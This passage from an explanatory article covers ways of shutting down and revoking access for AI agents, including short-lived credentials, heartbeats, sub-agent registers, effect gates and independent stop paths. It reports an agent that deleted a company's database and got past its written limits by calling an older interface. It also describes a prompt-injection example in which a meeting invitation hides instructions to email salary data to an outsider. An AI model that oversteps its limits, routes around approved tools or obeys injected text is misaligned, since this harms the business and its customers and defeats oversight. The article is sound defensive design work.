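Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds at these settings. He compares the 40-second limit with the hour for which a service might accept an ordinary OAuth token, a ninetyfold improvement. The comparison favors his design, because a service that queries the issuer can reject a revoked token well before the hour ends.

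He also tested five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini with a 20-second limit. After he stopped the parent, they made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he recorded and could have continued for most of an hour. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, stopping the top one cut off all the others within 16 seconds. These are good results for stopping a long-running problem, but agents can delete a database in fewer than 48 calls.

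The design cannot detect misbehaviour, so someone still has to notice the problem and stop the parent. An intruder who copied the parent's signing key could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and Deochake relies on protected hardware to prevent that. Every service also has to add the checks, which the shop can arrange for its own database but not for its payment provider. Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security company, and ran the tests on a workstation with simulated network faults.

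### When the issuer fails

As the AWS outage showed, an issuer's failure can cut off healthy programs whose credentials need renewal. How many agents it stops depends on how long their credentials last. Suppose an issuer is down for *D* minutes, each token lasts *L* minutes, and agents renew only when their tokens expire. If the expiry times are evenly spread, the share of agents that lose access is

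min(1, *D* / *L*)

A 15-minute outage would stop a quarter of the agents with 60-minute tokens and all agents with 10-minute tokens. With Deochake's recommended settings, legitimate sub-agents stop about 40 seconds after heartbeats stop.

Renewing tokens early has little downside. If agents renew a 10-minute token after five minutes, an issuer outage shorter than five minutes stops none of them, and a revoked agent can still keep access for at most ten minutes. A second issuer in a different location helps with longer outages, provided that a revocation reaches both.

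Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by two routes. In his simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats at random led services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate requests, and a second route cut this to 0.01%. The second route helps with random losses but not with an outage of the parent's machine, which would stop heartbeats on both routes.

He also suggests giving sub-agents some heartbeats in advance so they can keep working through an outage. But a sub-agent with an hour's supply can also continue for an hour after staff stop the parent, unless someone separately tells the services to stop trusting the parent's key. With this kind of credential, the longer a sub-agent can work through an outage, the longer it can generally keep its access after the parent is stopped.

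Deochake argues that refusing access is the right default when an agent could do irreversible harm. This is persuasive for an agent that pays refunds, since customers can wait an hour, but much less so for one that keeps a hospital's systems running. An organisation can also set different lifetimes for different permissions, for example letting an agent read records for an hour but make payments for only ten minutes at a time.

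### A register of sub-agents and delegated work

In July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last known copy of its research model. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a register that would make such a search shorter. It would record every new version or copy of an agent, along with its parent and its share of the parent's authority.

Without shares, copying an agent can also copy its budget. If an agent may spend $100 and its two successors each inherit the full permission, they can spend $200 between them. The register instead divides the original $100 between the successors. When a responder revokes an agent, a checkpoint outside the agents refuses every descendant that depends on that agent's authority, including any that was offline at the time and returns later. Restoring an old version counts as creating a new agent, so the old version's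 permissions don't return with it.

Zhu and Wang's software reached the expected decision in all 32 test cases, in each of two versions of the system, but these were small tests of situations they had defined themselves. The register covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint. The checkpoint refuses requests when it can't get a current record, so a failed register would stop agents that were behaving properly.

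Standards for revoking access across a chain of agents are at an early stage, and South calls the problem largely unsolved. If agents get each sub-agent's token from a central server, revocation is simpler but every handover takes longer. Some newer tokens let an agent create a narrower version for a sub-agent without contacting a server, which is faster but leaves no obvious way to cancel those versions. *ACAP* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would record each token's ancestry and revoke all its descendants together.

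A register of agents still omits the refund agent's nightly job and its queued refunds. The shop can include them by labelling each job and queue entry with the identity that created it. A useful test for this, from Surapani and colleagues' checklist for new agents, is whether revoking a task also stops calls that are already pending.

### An effect gate, and who approves what

PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions to the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the service receiving a request has to enforce the limits.

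An effect gate enforces them outside the model, and in Khan's tests it blocked every early action that went through it. The PocketOS agent, however, bypassed the tools Railway had built for agents and contacted an older interface directly. A gate around the approved tools would not have stopped this unless something also blocked other network connections.

Surapani and colleagues recommend placing gates both close to the model and at the services it calls, because one position is rarely enough. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains hidden instructions to email salary information to an outsider. A gate close to the model can detect that the instructions came from the invitation, but a sub-agent might call the email service by another route. A gate at the email service catches every message but has only a valid token and an outside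 address to check. Using both gates adds delay. They estimate that a detailed check of the task and its history could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, against about one millisecond for Khan's simple gate.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself before destructive actions. But when there are too many confirmations, people start approving requests without reading them. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, more than anyone can review.

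The shop can estimate how long it would take staff to approve the refund agent's decisions. If the agent handles 240 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes eight hours. If only refunds over $200 need approval, and one in ten exceeds that amount, the reviews take 48 minutes. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the damage from many small refunds that don't need approval.

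South supports this kind of arrangement, with limits set in advance and only unusual or risky requests sent to a person. The person can answer on a phone while the agent continues other work. Surapani and colleagues would always require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which is stricter than the shop's threshold. They also want each request to show the exact action, the amount and the text that prompted it. They consider the right number of requests an open question, and it probably depends as much on the reviewers as on the software.

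### A stop path that works when other things don't

Facebook's emergency connection failed along with its main network in 2021, and AWS customers had trouble logging in during the 2025 outage. Less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, the system controlling Railway's network also went offline because Google had suspended Railway's cloud account, according to *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) by Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway had spread that system over several data centres, but they all depended on one account.

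Staff need a way to stop an agent that has its own login, its own network connection and at least one control at a different company. For the refund agent, that company could be the payment provider. This setup gives staff another set of accounts to protect and test.

Identity providers now sell tools for shutting off agents. Okta offers a register of agents, short-lived tokens, a tool that looks for unregistered agents and a way to deactivate an agent. According to SC Media, Okta also assigns a human owner to each agent and can store and periodically rotate the credentials that agents need for other systems. In August, Okta (2026) made an identity system for agents available to all its customers, but the wider management features are in a separate product. South mentions a similar product from Microsoft and notes that different suppliers' systems don't work well together.

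Okta claims in a product announcement that its switch can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strays from its task. But in June, Okta's support page described the manual procedure, which didn't revoke existing tokens by itself.

ERNW independently timed how long Microsoft took to revoke access and got results ranging from seconds to minutes. These are only a rough guide because the tests covered people's accounts, not agents. A buyer can run a similar test by giving a harmless agent access to each important service, using the shutoff switch, and recording when each service first refuses a request.

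A central switch is convenient, but if it breaks, staff can't stop any agent. It is also an attractive target, because an intruder who controls it can shut down every agent at once. Several smaller controls reduce both risks. The shop could stop the refund agent at its host, at the issuer or at the payment provider, and any of the three would prevent most further refunds. The shop could also let one person stop a single agent but require two people to stop all of them or to restart any.

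Short-lived credentials also provide a backup when the switch and the credential issuer are part of the same system. An outage that disables the switch also prevents renewal, so the agent loses access when its current credential expires. If only the switch fails, the agent can keep renewing its credentials, and staff need one of the other controls.

### Records and settings outside the agent

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, and the request that Railway received is much better evidence of what the agent did.

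Responders need such records to survive the agent's removal, and they need to be sure the agent couldn't have changed them. Surapani and colleagues recommend a log that accepts new entries but no edits. Each entry can include a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. ACAP uses the same method to record when a credential was issued, passed on or revoked. The logs also need protection because they can contain customers' data and details of the agent's access.

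The agent's instructions, list of tools and schedule also belong in storage that it can read but not change. A responder can then compare the running agent with the approved version and rebuild it without copying anything from the old one. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever the tools change, because an agent that gains an email tool can do more even if its code hasn't changed. These approvals slow down improvements, and a company that changes its agent every day may struggle to keep up.

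### Undo and separate backups

Railway already let customers undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they had made it through the website, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume to an API deletion. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

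PocketOS was luckier. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then Railway recovered the lost data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up their own. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups.

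The case is good evidence for both measures, but they have limits. A later customer, docrocket-mad, erased data inside a database without deleting the volume, so the undo function for volumes didn't apply and the customer had to ask Railway to look for a disaster backup (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A business that needs its data back quickly should keep a copy it can restore itself, using a credential the agent can't reach.

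Delayed deletion also means paying to store unwanted data for longer, and it is a problem when a customer needs to remove sensitive data immediately. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The shop can, however, hold each refund for an hour before paying it, so that staff have time to cancel.

### A rehearsed substitute

The morning after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. This partly worked because the information existed elsewhere, but he expected the remaining billing errors to take weeks to fix.

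A business that has practised doing the work another way can switch off an agent with less hesitation. For the refund agent, staff could process all refunds by hand for half a day each month. They would find out how many they can manage, and new employees would learn to judge a claim. This would cost the shop extra wages and slow down refunds.

The evidence is mostly indirect. Facebook's drills helped it restart safely, and the Polish endoscopy study suggests that people's skills may fade when software helps with their work. Neither shows whether practice leads managers to stop a faulty agent sooner, although it is reasonable to expect that it does.

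### The refund agent, redesigned

The original refund agent could keep some access for 20 hours, mainly because it shared a payment key with three other services. In the new design, each of those services has its own key, and the refund agent has none. The agent sends its requests to a gateway, a small program the shop runs in front of the payment provider. The gateway checks the agent's 10-minute token, applies the refund limits, and then contacts the payment provider with a key the agent never sees. South suggests this kind of exchange for older services that accept only simple API keys.

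The database also accepts 10-minute tokens. The gateway fetches photographs from cloud storage, so the agent no longer needs a 12-hour session there. Suppose the shop again revokes access at 14:00, and each system checks only the token's signature and expiry time.

| What the agent uses | Original residual access time | New token issued | New residual access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 50 minutes | 13:55 | 5 minutes |
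| Cloud storage | 7 hours | 13:58 | 8 minutes |
| Payments | 20 hours | 13:52 | 2 minutes |
| Everything together | 20 hours | | 8 minutes |

In the worst case, a token issued just before the revocation keeps working for ten minutes, which is 120 times shorter than before. If the agent opened its own storage session at a provider like AWS, the worst case would be 15 minutes, because AWS doesn't issue shorter sessions.

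For payments, the shop can block the agent immediately because it controls the gateway. The gateway also holds refunds for an hour, so staff can cancel any that the agent approved just before it was blocked. The nightly job and both sub-agents have their own entries in the register, and the gateway blocks them too when staff revoke the refund agent's access.

These design choices help only once someone acts. If staff again wait until 14:55 to revoke access, the agent could keep working until 15:05. Most of that hour would now come from the delay by staff, so a better alert would help the shop more than cutting token lifetimes to five minutes.

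The gateway is a new weak point. If it fails, refunds stop, and an intruder who took it over could use the payment key. But it follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret customers' complaints, so hidden instructions in a complaint can't change those rules. The shop can also replace the gateway's key without interrupting invoicing, fraud checks or the monthly accounts.

### Choices, failures and evidence

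| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Revocation also cuts off people or other programs | More identities to manage | Good within one organisation, where such identities are in everyday use; weak between companies |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The agent can reach too much, or keeps access too long | Interrupted tasks; dependence on the issuer | Good; PocketOS shows the danger of a broad token |
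| Heartbeats | Sub-agents continue after their parent stops | A short outage stops healthy agents | Limited to Deochake's own tests and simulations |
| Register of sub-agents and delegated work | Responders miss a copy, a job or a queue entry | Constant upkeep; refusals when the register fails | The need is clear from OpenAI's search; Zhu and Wang's remedy has passed only small tests |
| Effect gate | Actions go ahead without approval or after a stop order | Slower actions; tired reviewers | Good in Khan's tests, for actions that pass through the gate |
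| Separate stop path | The fault also disables the stop control | More accounts to protect and test | Good evidence of the failure from several outages; less on how well separate paths work |
| Records and settings outside the agent | Responders can't tell what happened or rebuild safely | Storage, privacy risks and slower changes | Established practice for other software; little measurement for agents |
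| Undo and separate backups | The harm is over before anyone can respond | Storage, and delay before deletions and payments are final | Good for data, from PocketOS's recovery; no help with actions such as sent emails |
| Rehearsed substitute | Managers delay because they can't do without the agent | Staff time and slower service | Indirect, from outage drills and a study of doctors' skills |
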